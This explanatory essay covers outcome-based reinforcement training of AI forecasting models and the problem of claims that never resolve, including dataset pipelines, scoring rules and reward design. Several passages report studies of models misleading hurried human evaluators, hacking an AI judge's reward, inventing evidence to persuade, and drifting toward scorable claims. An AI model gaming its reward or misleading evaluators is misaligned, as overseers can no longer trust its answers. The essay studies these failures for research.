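# Claims that never resolve and AI models trained on outcomes

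## Claims that resolve and claims that never do

Outcome training rewards an AI model according to what later happened in the world. For example, the model gives a 70% probability that a parliament will pass a bill. After the vote, a formula computes a score from the probability and the result, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers use the method mainly to build forecasting models. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used it in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* to train a small model to match much larger commercial ones at forecasting.

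The method needs claims that resolve, meaning that an agreed source shows them to be true or false, so that someone can score an answer. Many of the claims people most want help with never resolve, such as claims about what would have happened under a different policy, what a decision will do to people decades from now, why one particular firm failed, or whether a reform was worthwhile. This problem is older than language models. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) say that human forecasting tournaments have neglected policy questions partly because nobody can check the answers afterwards.

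### What it takes for a claim to resolve

Chandak and colleagues illustrate their format with a question about who will become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. It comes with a source (the parliament's official announcement), a date, and an answer format (the full name as given in the announcement), so anyone who reads the announcement can mark the answer. Questions in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training forecasting agents, likewise have an exact event, a measurement source and a resolution date. *Forecast-Dojo* also tells the agent that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero, however good the reasoning.

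Most amateur attempts to write a resolvable question fail because of the wording. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the large forecasting site Metaculus, includes a test that the site credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the thing happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because someone who could see the whole century would still have to decide what counts as decline. The advice in such cases is to ask several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. Those questions resolve, but none of them is quite the one the writer started with.

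Even ordinary words can make a claim hard to resolve. Rethink Priorities, a research institute, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for under $100. By the end of 2021 it was unclear how to settle the bet, because its terms didn't define "regularly" or "restaurant", and it went to an arbiter.

A precise claim can still lack a usable source. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a 1967 forecast that the US would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers who later checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. In other cases, the data needed to resolve a question do not exist. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 machine-written questions and found three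 that had no answer for this reason, including one where a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The paper puts the overall failure rate for its questions at about 4%, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus.

A question can be about the true answer or about what a named source will report, and Metaculus' checklist has moderators ask which one is meant. The two usually match, but they can differ, for example when a traffic camera is broken.

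All of these problems come from drafting or record-keeping, and a careful writer can prevent many of them. Other claims stay unsettled no matter how well someone writes them.

### Six claims about one congestion charge

Suppose a city starts charging cars to enter its centre in January 2027, and a developer is collecting training questions about the charge that summer. The developer might come across the following six claims.

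| Kind | Claim |
|---|---|
| Resolvable | Fewer than 2 million cars enter the zone in March 2027, by the count that the city's transport authority publishes in April 2027. |
| Not yet resolved | Fewer than 2 million cars enter the zone in March 2032, by the same authority's count. |
| Long-term effect | Children who live in the zone in 2060 have healthier lungs than children who lived there in 2026. |
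| Counterfactual | Without the charge, 2.4 million cars would have entered the zone in March 2027. |
| Causal attribution | The furniture shop on Station Road closed in May 2027 because of the charge. |
| Value judgment | The charge is fair. |

The March 2027 claim can be checked immediately because the authority has published its count. The 2032 claim is just as well made, but it can't be checked for another five years.

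The claim about lungs might resolve too, if doctors test comparable groups of children in both periods and in the same way, but they may well not. Open Philanthropy points out that a quantity which an agency measures reliably when someone makes a forecast may no longer be measured reliably by the due date. Even if the tests happen, the result will arrive more than thirty years after the developer needed it, too late to use for training. Here, an unresolvable claim is one that future observations will never settle, or will settle too late to be useful for training. The border between "not yet resolved" and "unresolvable" therefore depends on how long a developer is willing to wait, and reasonable people could put it at two years or at ten.

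Waiting won't resolve the counterfactual claim, because March 2027 happened only once, with the charge in place. The claim is precise, down to the number of cars, but even Tetlock's clairvoyant couldn't settle it, because a clairvoyant sees only what happens.

New York City began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used data from other large American cities to estimate what would have happened without the toll. Compared with that estimate, the toll raised speeds inside the zone by 11% and had little effect on air quality or consumer spending. At the first anniversary, state officials said that weekday car speeds were up 4% and air pollution was down 22%, according to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*. A city report in August 2026 found that virtually none of the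 changes in measured pollution were statistically significant, according to *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (Spangler, 2026). Different sensors and different roads probably explain some of the disagreement. But better sensors would not remove it entirely, because any claim about the toll's effect depends on an estimate of what the city would have been like without it.

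Asking for two conditional forecasts, one of traffic if the city brings in a charge and one of traffic if it doesn't, doesn't solve the problem, because the difference between them may not be the charge's effect. Karger and colleagues explain why, using mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one. Similarly, cities probably turn to congestion charges when their traffic is getting worse.

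The claim that the charge closed the furniture shop also depends on a counterfactual, namely whether the shop would have survived without the charge. It is harder to settle than the traffic claim because it concerns a single case. The shop's closure is a matter of record, but the owner may blame the charge, the landlord may blame the owner, and a rival may have opened down the road. Even if someone established beyond doubt that the charge closed three shops in every hundred, we still wouldn't know whether the shop on Station Road was one of the three.

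Two people could agree on every fact about the charge, including what would have happened without it, and still disagree about whether it is fair. One may be thinking of hospital cleaners who drive in for the night shift, the other of children who live beside the main road. Further observation might change either person's mind, but there is no agreed source for deciding who is right.

Real questions usually span several rows of the table. "Was the charge worth it?" involves revenue, which resolves; time saved, which is counterfactual; health effects, which are counterfactual and decades away; and a weighing of all these, which is a value judgment. Even a plain headline can mix types of claim. New York's transport authority announced that 27 million fewer vehicles had entered the zone in the charge's first year. Cameras can count the vehicles that entered, but "fewer" needs a baseline. If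 the reader takes it to mean fewer than would have entered without the charge, the claim is counterfactual.

### How the reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy analyst Helen Toner describes how developers use it for reasoning models. They give the model a problem, let it try, and make the kind of reasoning it used more likely if it led to a correct answer and less likely if it led to a wrong one. They repeat this many times. Automatic grading removes the human grader as the bottleneck, so developers can run as many attempts as their computers allow.

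Suppose outcome training uses the March 2027 claim and a model whose training text ends in 2026, before the result is known. The model estimates the claim's probability four times, reasoning from scratch each time, and gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The count turns out to be below 2 million, so the claim is true.

Now each answer gets a score. A formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score is a scoring rule, and the usual one here is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. The four answers score 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.64. Since reinforcement learning maximises a reward, developers flip the sign, and *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives the reward as

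R = −(p − y)²

*FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same formula to reward agents for their forecasts of live events once those events resolve. An answer without a readable probability gets −1, the worst possible reward.

The last step compares each answer's reward with the average, which is about −0.25 in the example. The algorithm makes the reasoning behind 0.9 and 0.7 more likely, barely changes the likelihood of the 0.5 answer, and makes the 0.2 answer much less likely.

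The forecast of 0.9 scored better than 0.7 here, even if 0.7 was the better reading of the evidence. This is unavoidable on a single question. As Bosse and colleagues point out, the right answer to a forecasting question is a probability, and we see only one draw from it. Over many questions, the reward favors calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that no single result can show that a forecast was wrong, because about 30% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 turn out false.

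Whether training pushes toward calibration depends on the scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. For example, a forecaster who believes a claim has a 0.7 chance of being true can compute her expected Brier score for each probability she might state.

| She states | Score if true | Score if false | Expected score |
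|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the two middle ones by 0.7 and 0.3. Her expected score is best when she states the 0.7 she believes, and exaggerating to 0.9 worsens it exactly as much as hedging to 0.5. In general, if she believes *b* and states *p*, her expected score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which she can't change, and the first is zero only when she states what she believes. The formula also shows why training needs so many questions. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.6 does worse by only 0.01 on average, while the score on any one question varies by far more than that.

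Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty is the distance between statement and outcome, rather than its square, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1.0, so she does better by lying. The standard reward for mathematics and coding problems, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) writes as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, does not depend on stated confidence. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration. They also found that with the Brier score alone, the model did not explore answers to hard questions enough, so they combined the two.

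All these formulas contain *y*, and in the summer of 2027 the developer has no value of *y* for five of the six claims about the congestion charge.

### Why developers want outcomes rather than a judge

The obvious substitute is to have a person or another AI model rate the answer and to use the rating as the reward. A judge can rate anything, including the claim about fairness. But as Toner notes, an AI judge's rating is not guaranteed to track what the developer cares about. Training makes this worse because it reinforces whatever raises the rating.

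In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards designed to imitate human approval. They then gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten to judge a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programs and, in one version, from 41.0% to 65.1% on the reading questions. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less. The models were small by current standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, but the comparison between the two rewards is still informative.

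AI judges have the same weakness. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. At their best, models trained on the judge's reward reached 72.6% on held-out problems, compared with 77.3% for models rewarded by checking the answer. The decline after the peak is more worrying than this modest gap, because a developer without correct answers can't see when to stop training. Adding a second player who criticises each solution before the judge decides raised the peak to 74.7% and largely prevented the decline, which suggests that a judge's opinion can be a workable reward but needs safeguards.

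In an extreme case, described in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models only for shifting a listener's belief. The models played prosecutors in old London criminal trials, arguing from a fixed list of evidence before an AI juror. Against a stubborn juror, they made about one invented claim per game at first and more than six after 100 training steps. The paper calls this reward "outcome-only", but the outcome it scores is the juror's belief, whereas outcome training in the sense used here scores against the truth. Nobody would choose this reward to get honest answers, but rewarding a judge's approval differs from it only in degree, because approval is also a belief that the model can shift.

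A model's arguments can't change the number of cars that entered the zone in March 2027. This is the argument for training on outcomes, and it holds even when some results are recorded wrongly. Someone or something has to look up each result, and the automatic resolver that Bosse and colleagues built was wrong on 4 of the 100 questions their expert checked. But the resolver uses sources and doesn't use the forecaster's argument, so being more persuasive doesn't help a forecaster benefit from its mistakes.

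The outcome can be used to check only the probability in an answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices on the reading questions, the explanations stayed unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because the reward didn't depend on them. This may not matter much for a forecast about March traffic, where the user wants the number, but an answer about why a shop closed is mostly explanation.

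Users will also ask a model trained on thousands of resolved claims about the shop, whether the charge was fair, and what it will do to their grandchildren's lungs. The training might improve the model's answers to such questions, make no difference, or lead it to answer a related question that has a published count instead. Which of these happens, and can a developer extend the reward to claims that will never have an outcome without returning the scoring to a judge whom the model can persuade?

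## Building a training set from resolved claims and counting what it leaves out

To train a model, developers need thousands of questions on many subjects, not just a few about one congestion charge, and people write them slowly. Several recent datasets therefore come from a pipeline in which one language model writes candidate questions and another rejects most of them. Claims that the first model never proposes or the second rejects are not used to calculate the reward.

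Chandak and colleagues published their prompts and a count of the questions left after each step, so readers can see how many questions each step removed. They call the dataset OpenForesight and the trained model OpenForecaster. The paper's version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a new title, *Curating the Future*.

### From a news article to a training question

The pipeline starts with 248,321 English-language news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of them, the Hindustan Times 32%, and the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN the rest. Old news works as training material because a language model has no information about events after its training text ends. Developers can therefore train the model to predict those events without waiting for them to happen.

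The language model DeepSeek-v3 reads each article and writes three questions with answers. Its instructions require each answer to appear word for word in the article, be no more than three words long, and not be a number. The event must already have happened, and the article must not call the answer tentative, estimated or likely. A second model, Llama-4-Maverick, then checks, selects and edits the questions.

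| Step | Questions left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions written per article | 744,963 | |
| Validity check | 295,274 | 449,689 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 | 138,014 |
| Removal of leaked answers | 150,500 | 6,760 |
| Answer-type filter | 62,279 | 88,221 |
| Only questions resolving after 1 January 2024 | 52,183 | 10,096 |

Only 7% of the candidate questions remain after filtering. The validity check rejects 60% of the candidates, most commonly because the article doesn't unambiguously establish the given answer. The next step keeps one question per article, preferring the one that matters to the most people, so it must discard many good questions.

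A leaked answer is one that the question itself gives away, for example when the background to "Who will become prime minister?" names the person appointed. More than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer in this way, even though the instructions forbade it. The checking model rewrote most of these passages, and a simple text search caught the rest, so this step removed few questions. A model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, probably because it learned to look for leaked answers. It improved when trained instead on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more when trained on just 10,000 questions that had passed every filter.

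The answer-type filter, which excludes numeric answers, removes 59% of the questions that reach it. Names of people make up about 45% of the answers in the dataset, and places another 20%. Colours account for 1.5%, slightly more than organisations. For an article on the first year of a congestion charge, the pipeline can keep a question about which official will announce the results. It can't keep one about how far traffic will fall, even though that question resolves just as well and most people would rather know its answer.

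The dataset also contains no long-form forecasts, such as a page on how a charge will change a city. Chandak and colleagues left these out because it is unclear how to grade them.

The largest exclusion happens before the counting starts, so the table can't show it. The answer to "How many cars would have entered the zone without the charge?" is a number, but an article can only estimate it. A writing model that follows its instructions will never propose the question, so it appears neither among the 52,183 questions kept nor among the 692,780 discarded. The same is true of whether the charge is fair. These instructions are sensible for getting reliable rewards. Another model, given the source articles, answered 95% of the final questions correctly, and the whole training set cost about $2,200 to make.

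### The reward, and a model that answered "Unknown"

For each question, OpenForecaster gives a short answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. A small language model compares the answer with the one from the article, so that "Geoffrey Hinton" matches "Geoffrey Everest Hinton". The reward is

R = 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²] if the answer is right

R = −q² if the answer is wrong

The 1 at the start of the first line is a reward for accuracy. The rest is a version of the Brier score, with the sign reversed as before and the values shifted so that an answer given with zero confidence scores zero.

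Chandak and colleagues compared this reward with each of its two parts alone. Training on accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its Brier score, on their reversed scale, was below zero, worse than if it had given every answer zero confidence. Training on the Brier part alone improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, in about 40% of cases. The combined reward cut this to about 4% and gave the best accuracy, with a Brier score as good as with the Brier part alone.

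The arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose the model's best guess has a probability *b* of being right, and the model reports that probability honestly. Its expected reward from the Brier part is

b × [1 − (1 − b)²] − (1 − b) × b² = b²

For a hard question where the best guess has a 10% chance of being right, the expected reward without the accuracy part is 0.01, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0. The model gains almost nothing by naming its guess, and random variation in training easily hides a difference that small. The accuracy part adds *b*, the chance that the guess is right, raising the expected reward to 0.11. It gives the model no incentive to exaggerate its confidence, because it doesn't depend on *q*, the confidence the model states.

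The rest of the training follows the method for the March 2027 claim, with eight attempts at each question instead of four. The prompt includes up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the question resolved. Because the dataset has no yes-or-no questions, the researchers added about 2,000 from Metaculus and used the ordinary Brier reward for them.

A smaller experiment supported the addition. Training only on short-answer questions raised accuracy on such questions from 19.3% to 22.4%, but did not improve forecasts on Metaculus' yes-or-no questions. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with short answers. Both kinds of question are about the news, and both resolve. If a change of format can block much of the benefit, I would not assume without a test that the training also improves answers about counterfactuals, which never resolve.

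### What the training improved

The main test set has 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets that supplied none of the training articles. OpenForecaster, a small model with 8 billion parameters, answered 33% of them correctly. This was more than Qwen3-235B, which is almost thirty times its size, and its Brier score was better than GPT-OSS-120B's. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. Accuracy fell gradually from the May questions to the August ones, as one would expect if events further ahead are harder to predict.

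Chandak and colleagues filtered the test questions even more strictly than the training questions. They started with 1,000, removed those that a model with a search engine couldn't answer, and then rejected by hand any that were too local, had several possible answers, or rested on an announced plan. The scores therefore measure forecasting on questions with clear answers that a search could find. Gains varied by subject. On a separate set of questions from the Guardian, accuracy rose from 21.7% to 33.3% on world news, which had only 20 questions, and didn't change on sport.

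Calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (short facts), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). A better-calibrated model can use a simple rule, such as answering "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%. Chandak and colleagues reported fewer invented answers on SimpleQA in an earlier workshop version of the paper. The improvement transferred to these subjects even though nobody trained the model on them. But all three tests have answer keys, so a developer can't use them to check whether the model's confidence is any more trustworthy when no key exists.

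*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that models trained to forecast can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. Its method estimates a probability from a model's internal activity. For one forecasting model tested on OpenForesight, these estimates were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities in its answers.

The closest thing to a test without outcomes used questions about events up to 2028. The researchers checked whether the model's forecasts contradicted one another, for example whether its probabilities for an event and for its opposite added up to 1. According to the paper's main text, contradictions fell by 44% on one measure and 19% on another, but its detailed results give 15% and 4%. The smaller figures match the averages of the ten individual checks, so they are safer to use. On the check of events and their opposites, the trained model did worse than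 before training, by 46% and 37% on the two measures.

### How other systems treat questions without an answer

*FutureWorld* trains agents to predict events that have not happened yet. Every evening at 20:00, the system gives its agents 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. At 20:30 the following evening, it looks up the answers. Over five days, it found no answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions and dropped them from training.

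That is a large loss, but few of these questions are likely to be unresolvable. Some sources publish late, and some events are postponed or cancelled. The paper notes that many of the missing answers might appear later, and its daily benchmark waits two days for this reason. Under the definition used here, most of the dropped questions are not yet resolved, and a system that waited longer could recover them. An earlier filter removes any question that public evidence couldn't settle, so the counterfactuals never reach this stage.

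Dropping late answers may also distort the mix of questions that remain. If postponed events are dropped more often than those that happen on schedule, the agents will see too many on-time events. Developers could check this by looking up the dropped questions a month later and comparing their answers with those of the questions that were kept.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes each question using only news published before a cutoff date. A separate model then searches later news for the outcome. Because the questions are written without access to later news, some never get an answer, and the system discards any that it can't resolve with high confidence. The final dataset has 5,120 training questions about events days or weeks ahead. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that automatic question writing and resolution may leave gaps in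 coverage, but they don't report how many questions were discarded. A developer copying this method should keep the discarded questions, because they show what a question writer proposes before anyone knows which answers exist.

The reward here is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this rule is proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more. A model that gives 1% to something that then happens gets −4.6, while the Brier reward would be −0.98. Training improved the Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

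Prediction markets offer questions that somebody else has already resolved. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,113 training questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. Each question had at least $5,000 of trading and a market price between 10% and 90% at the time of the forecast, 7 to 90 days before resolution. The model runs its own searches during training, so the reward shapes how it gathers evidence as well as how it reaches a probability. The training set leaves out questions without an answer because it includes only resolved markets, and a market can't pay out without a rule for settling it.

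The trained model reportedly beat every frontier model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, by 0.254 against 0.256 on a version of the Brier score, where lower is better. But always saying 50% would have scored 0.25 on that test, so the result is weak evidence of how well any of these models forecast without seeing the market price. The gain in calibration is more convincing. The average gap between confidence and results fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

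Bosse and colleagues built their pipeline to make questions for evaluation, but a developer could use it for training. It turned 2,500 pieces of text into 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, or about 11%. To pass one of the checks, a question must be rated "very certainly yes" on whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it automatically. This is stricter than requiring that the question have an answer. The agents struggle to search databases behind search forms and to show that an obscure event did not happen.

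A fifth of the source texts explained company revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035, but the pipeline could only use them to write questions that would resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The paper leaves conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government adopts a policy, to future work.

### Which subjects and which answers get in

Even among resolvable claims, a dataset over-represents whatever its source records most. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined ForecastBench, a public benchmark with 6,402 questions in the version studied. More than half concern security and defence, and 3,220 of these come from a single database of armed conflicts and follow a few fixed templates. The questions from Polymarket are heavily weighted toward sport. Another site, Manifold, has many personal questions, such as whether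 the asker will go to the gym that day.

Paleka and colleagues point out that news is biased toward things that happen and rarely mentions dull things that predictably didn't. Working backwards from an article can also produce a question nobody would have asked in advance. Their example, from an earlier dataset, is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a particular street in Detroit. In contrast, when Bosse and colleagues' system wrote questions before the outcomes were known, about 71% resolved "no". Many were about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and it almost never did. So a model could learn to lean toward "yes" or "no" from how the developer collected the questions.

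A subtler bias affects claims with distant deadlines. Suppose a developer in 2026 has 100 claims of the form "this will happen before 2036". Ten have already resolved as true, and the other ninety are still open. A training set of resolved claims would contain only those ten, and a model trained on it would learn that such claims always come true. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in real benchmarks. In one, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had already resolved.

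Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by now. This improves the quality of the data, but it removes all 100 claims, including the ten with known outcomes. A developer who applies this rule therefore ends up with fewer long-term claims than one who doesn't.

### Auditing a dataset

A developer can measure these exclusions with a few days of work. The pipeline must first save every candidate it rejects and the step that rejected it. The developer then draws a random sample of the rejected candidates and a sample of real users' questions, and labels both using the six kinds of claim from the congestion charge example. Two people should label each question independently, because some are hard to place. For example, "What will investigators name as the cause of the fire?" resolves when the investigators report, but "What caused the fire?" is a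 causal attribution. For a compound question such as "Was the charge worth it?", the labelers can label the part that the user most needs answered.

The following figures are invented, to illustrate the method.

| Kind of claim | Share of 200 discarded candidates | Share of 200 user questions |
|---|---|---|
| Resolvable | 74% | 31% |
| Not yet resolved | 18% | 11% |
| Long-term effect | 3% | 9% |
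| Counterfactual | 2% | 19% |
| Causal attribution | 2% | 14% |
| Value judgment | 1% | 16% |

A developer who looked only at the discarded candidates would underestimate what the training set leaves out. The last four kinds of claim make up 58% of what users ask but only 8% of the discards. Nearly three quarters of the discards were resolvable claims with some defect, such as a vague deadline or a leaked answer. Few claims of the last four kinds reached the filters, so the filters can't be responsible for most of the gap. The cause must lie in the source texts or in the instructions to the writing model, and loosening the filters would hardly help.

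To find out which, the developer can give the writing model the same articles and ask it to list the questions a reader would most want answered, whether or not anyone can check the answers. If many counterfactuals appear, the original instructions were keeping them out. If not, the articles are a poor guide to what users want to know.

Samples of 200 are large enough to detect gaps of this size, since the 19% for counterfactuals has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But samples of 200 are too small to show much about individual steps. In a random sample of 200 from OpenForesight's discarded candidates, about 130 would come from the validity check and two from the removal of leaked answers. A developer who wants to judge each filter should sample each step separately, then weight the results by the number of questions it removed.

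The developer can also use the labels to decide what to do with each claim. Many of the resolvable claims can be made usable by rewriting them, for example by turning a numeric question into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, like the one about 2 million cars. Claims that are not yet resolved need a later look-up date. Rewriting and waiting won't produce an outcome for the other kinds, so the developer has to decide whether to train on them by some other means or leave them out.

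### Selection by the builders and change in the model

An audit describes choices people made before training. A model trained on a dataset with no counterfactuals won't necessarily avoid them or answer them worse, since training might not change those answers. Drift is a change in the model itself, and a developer can detect it only by comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after training.

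Two of the experiments on OpenForecaster show how to separate the effects of the data from those of the reward. In one, Chandak and colleagues compared filtered with unfiltered questions under the same reward, so the difference in the results came from the data. In the other, they compared the three rewards on the same data, so the reward caused the "Unknown" answers in 40% of cases, and no audit of the dataset could have predicted them.

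When a model may decline to answer, a change in which questions it answers can look like a change in calibration. The model that Afifi and colleagues used gave forecasts for 79% of the test questions before training and nearly all of them afterwards. During training, declining earned a reward of 0.55 and a 50% forecast earned 0.75, so the reward favored answering. The researchers measured calibration only on submitted forecasts, so the before and after figures cover different sets of questions, and part of the improvement could come from that difference. Their main score avoids the problem by treating every missing forecast as 50%.

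The developer can reuse the 200 user questions from the audit for this comparison. The developer asks the model all of them before and after training, counts the refusals, and labels the claims in each answer by the same six kinds. If a user asks whether the charge closed the furniture shop and the trained model replies with a forecast of next year's shop closures, the labels for the question and answer will no longer match.

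## Setting the reward for claims that cannot be scored

Outcome training can directly reward a model for switching from a claim about the furniture shop to a forecast of shop closures only if the model has some choice about which claims to make.

In most published systems, including OpenForecaster and *FutureWorld*, the model receives finished questions and doesn't choose which claims to make. If every training prompt is a fixed, resolvable question, the model can't get a higher reward by switching to a more measurable claim.

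A model chooses which claims to make when it writes reports, picks sub-questions or plans research. If it is asked whether the charge was worth it, it might make ten claims, only some of which resolve. The developer still has to decide what reward to assign to the rest, and that decision affects which claims the model makes next time.

### A model with two options

The following calculation is an illustration, far simpler than a real training run. Suppose a model ends each report on the charge with a single claim. With probability *p* it makes a measurable claim, such as a forecast of March traffic, which earns *r* on average. Otherwise it makes an unresolvable claim, such as why the shop closed, and the developer gives it a fixed reward *b*. The expected reward is

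J = p r + (1 − p) b

Training changes *p* through its log-odds, x = ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. A small rise in *x* raises *p* by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope of the expected reward is

dJ/dx = (r − b) p (1 − p)

This slope is called the policy gradient. At each step, training multiplies it by a step size and adds the result to *x*.

With *r* = 0.2, *b* = 0 and a step size of 1, the slope at *p* = 0.5 is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so one step moves *p* only to about 0.512. *p* reaches about 0.8 after 33 steps and 0.9 after 66. Progress then slows because the model rarely makes the unresolvable claim, so training rarely compares the two. *p* reaches 0.99 only after about 540 steps.

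The formula contains only the gap between the two rewards. It has no term for how much the reader needed to know about the shop, or for how well the model could have judged the matter. The model would stop mentioning shop closures in its reports even if it understood them as well as before.

The illustration is useful mainly for showing the direction of the pressure and what would reverse it. The 66 steps are not a prediction, because a real model chooses among far more claims, its step size means something different, and developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model.

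### The same score can push either way

The ordinary Brier reward is never above zero, and the forecaster who honestly stated 0.7 had an expected reward of −0.21. So a developer who uses this reward and gives unresolvable claims zero has roughly r = −0.2 and b = 0. The slope is the same size as before but has the opposite sign, and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in 66 steps. The model drifts toward claims nobody can score because even a good forecast earns less than the zero those claims receive.

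Now suppose the developer adds 1 to every Brier score to make the rewards easier to read. The average for measurable claims becomes 0.8, and *p* rises to 0.9 in about 16 steps. Both versions are proper scoring rules. The added 1 makes a difference only when some answers don't receive it, because training compares each answer with the average, and a constant added to every answer cancels.

OpenForecaster's reward is positive on average for an honest forecaster, while the logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues used is never above zero. Neither reward could make a model favor or avoid scorable claims in the original work, because the questions were fixed. But if a developer used these rewards to train models to write reports, and gave zero to claims that couldn't be scored, OpenForecaster's reward would push a model toward scorable claims and the logarithmic reward would push it away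 from them. *FutureWorld* gives −1 to an answer without a readable probability. Applying that rule to unresolvable claims would push a model strongly toward measurable ones.

The same incentive applies when a model chooses among claims that can be scored. Under the Brier reward, a calibrated forecaster expects −0.25 on a coin toss and about −0.01 on something 99% certain. A model that picks its own forecasts can therefore improve its score by choosing near-certain claims, such as that the transport authority will still exist in March.

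### Zero, left out, or paid the average

A developer has three simple ways to treat a claim without a score: give it zero, leave it out of the average, or set *b* equal to *r*.

| Treatment of the unresolvable claim | *p* after 66 steps if r = 0.2 | *p* after 66 steps if r = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Give it zero | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Leave it out of the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Set *b* equal to *r* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

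Suppose the model makes four attempts at a report. Two end with measurable claims about traffic, which score 0.3 and 0.1, and two end with claims about the shop, which can't be scored. If the shop claims get zero, the average is 0.1. One traffic attempt is 0.2 above the average, the other is equal to it, and each shop attempt is 0.1 below it, so training shifts the model toward traffic. If the developer leaves out the shop attempts and averages only the other two, the average is 0.2. One traffic attempt is then 0.1 above the average and the other is 0.1 below it, so their effects on the choice of subject cancel. The model still learns to forecast more like the attempt that scored 0.3. Giving each shop claim 0.2 produces the same average and the same differences from it.

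This is easy to get wrong in code. If the program skips the shop attempts when it updates the model but still counts them as zeros in the average, the measurable attempts look better than they should, and the drift comes back.

If *b* is set equal to *r*, it has to be updated whenever *r* changes. If training improves the forecasts and *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while *b* stays at 0.2, *b* will be 0.1 too low. Traffic in a quiet month is also easier to forecast than an election, so a single value of *b* for all prompts will be too low for some and too high for others. Setting *b* to the average reward of the scored attempts at each prompt adjusts for both problems, but the model learns nothing from a prompt when only one attempt has a score.

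Neither treatment is neutral for each individual claim. Suppose a report contains three measurable claims scoring 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and its reward is the average of whatever can be scored. Rewording the weakest claim too vaguely to be scored raises the average from 0.2 to 0.25. One defence is to base the reward only on a fixed list of forecasts that every report must include, so that the model cannot choose which claims count.

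Removing the pressure on choice still doesn't teach the model whether the charge closed the shop. "The charge closed it" and "the charge didn't close it" both earn *b*, so the formula gives a gap of zero between them. For the reward to favour the true statement, *b* would have to depend on which one is true, and the developer doesn't know that.

### Evidence from nearby experiments

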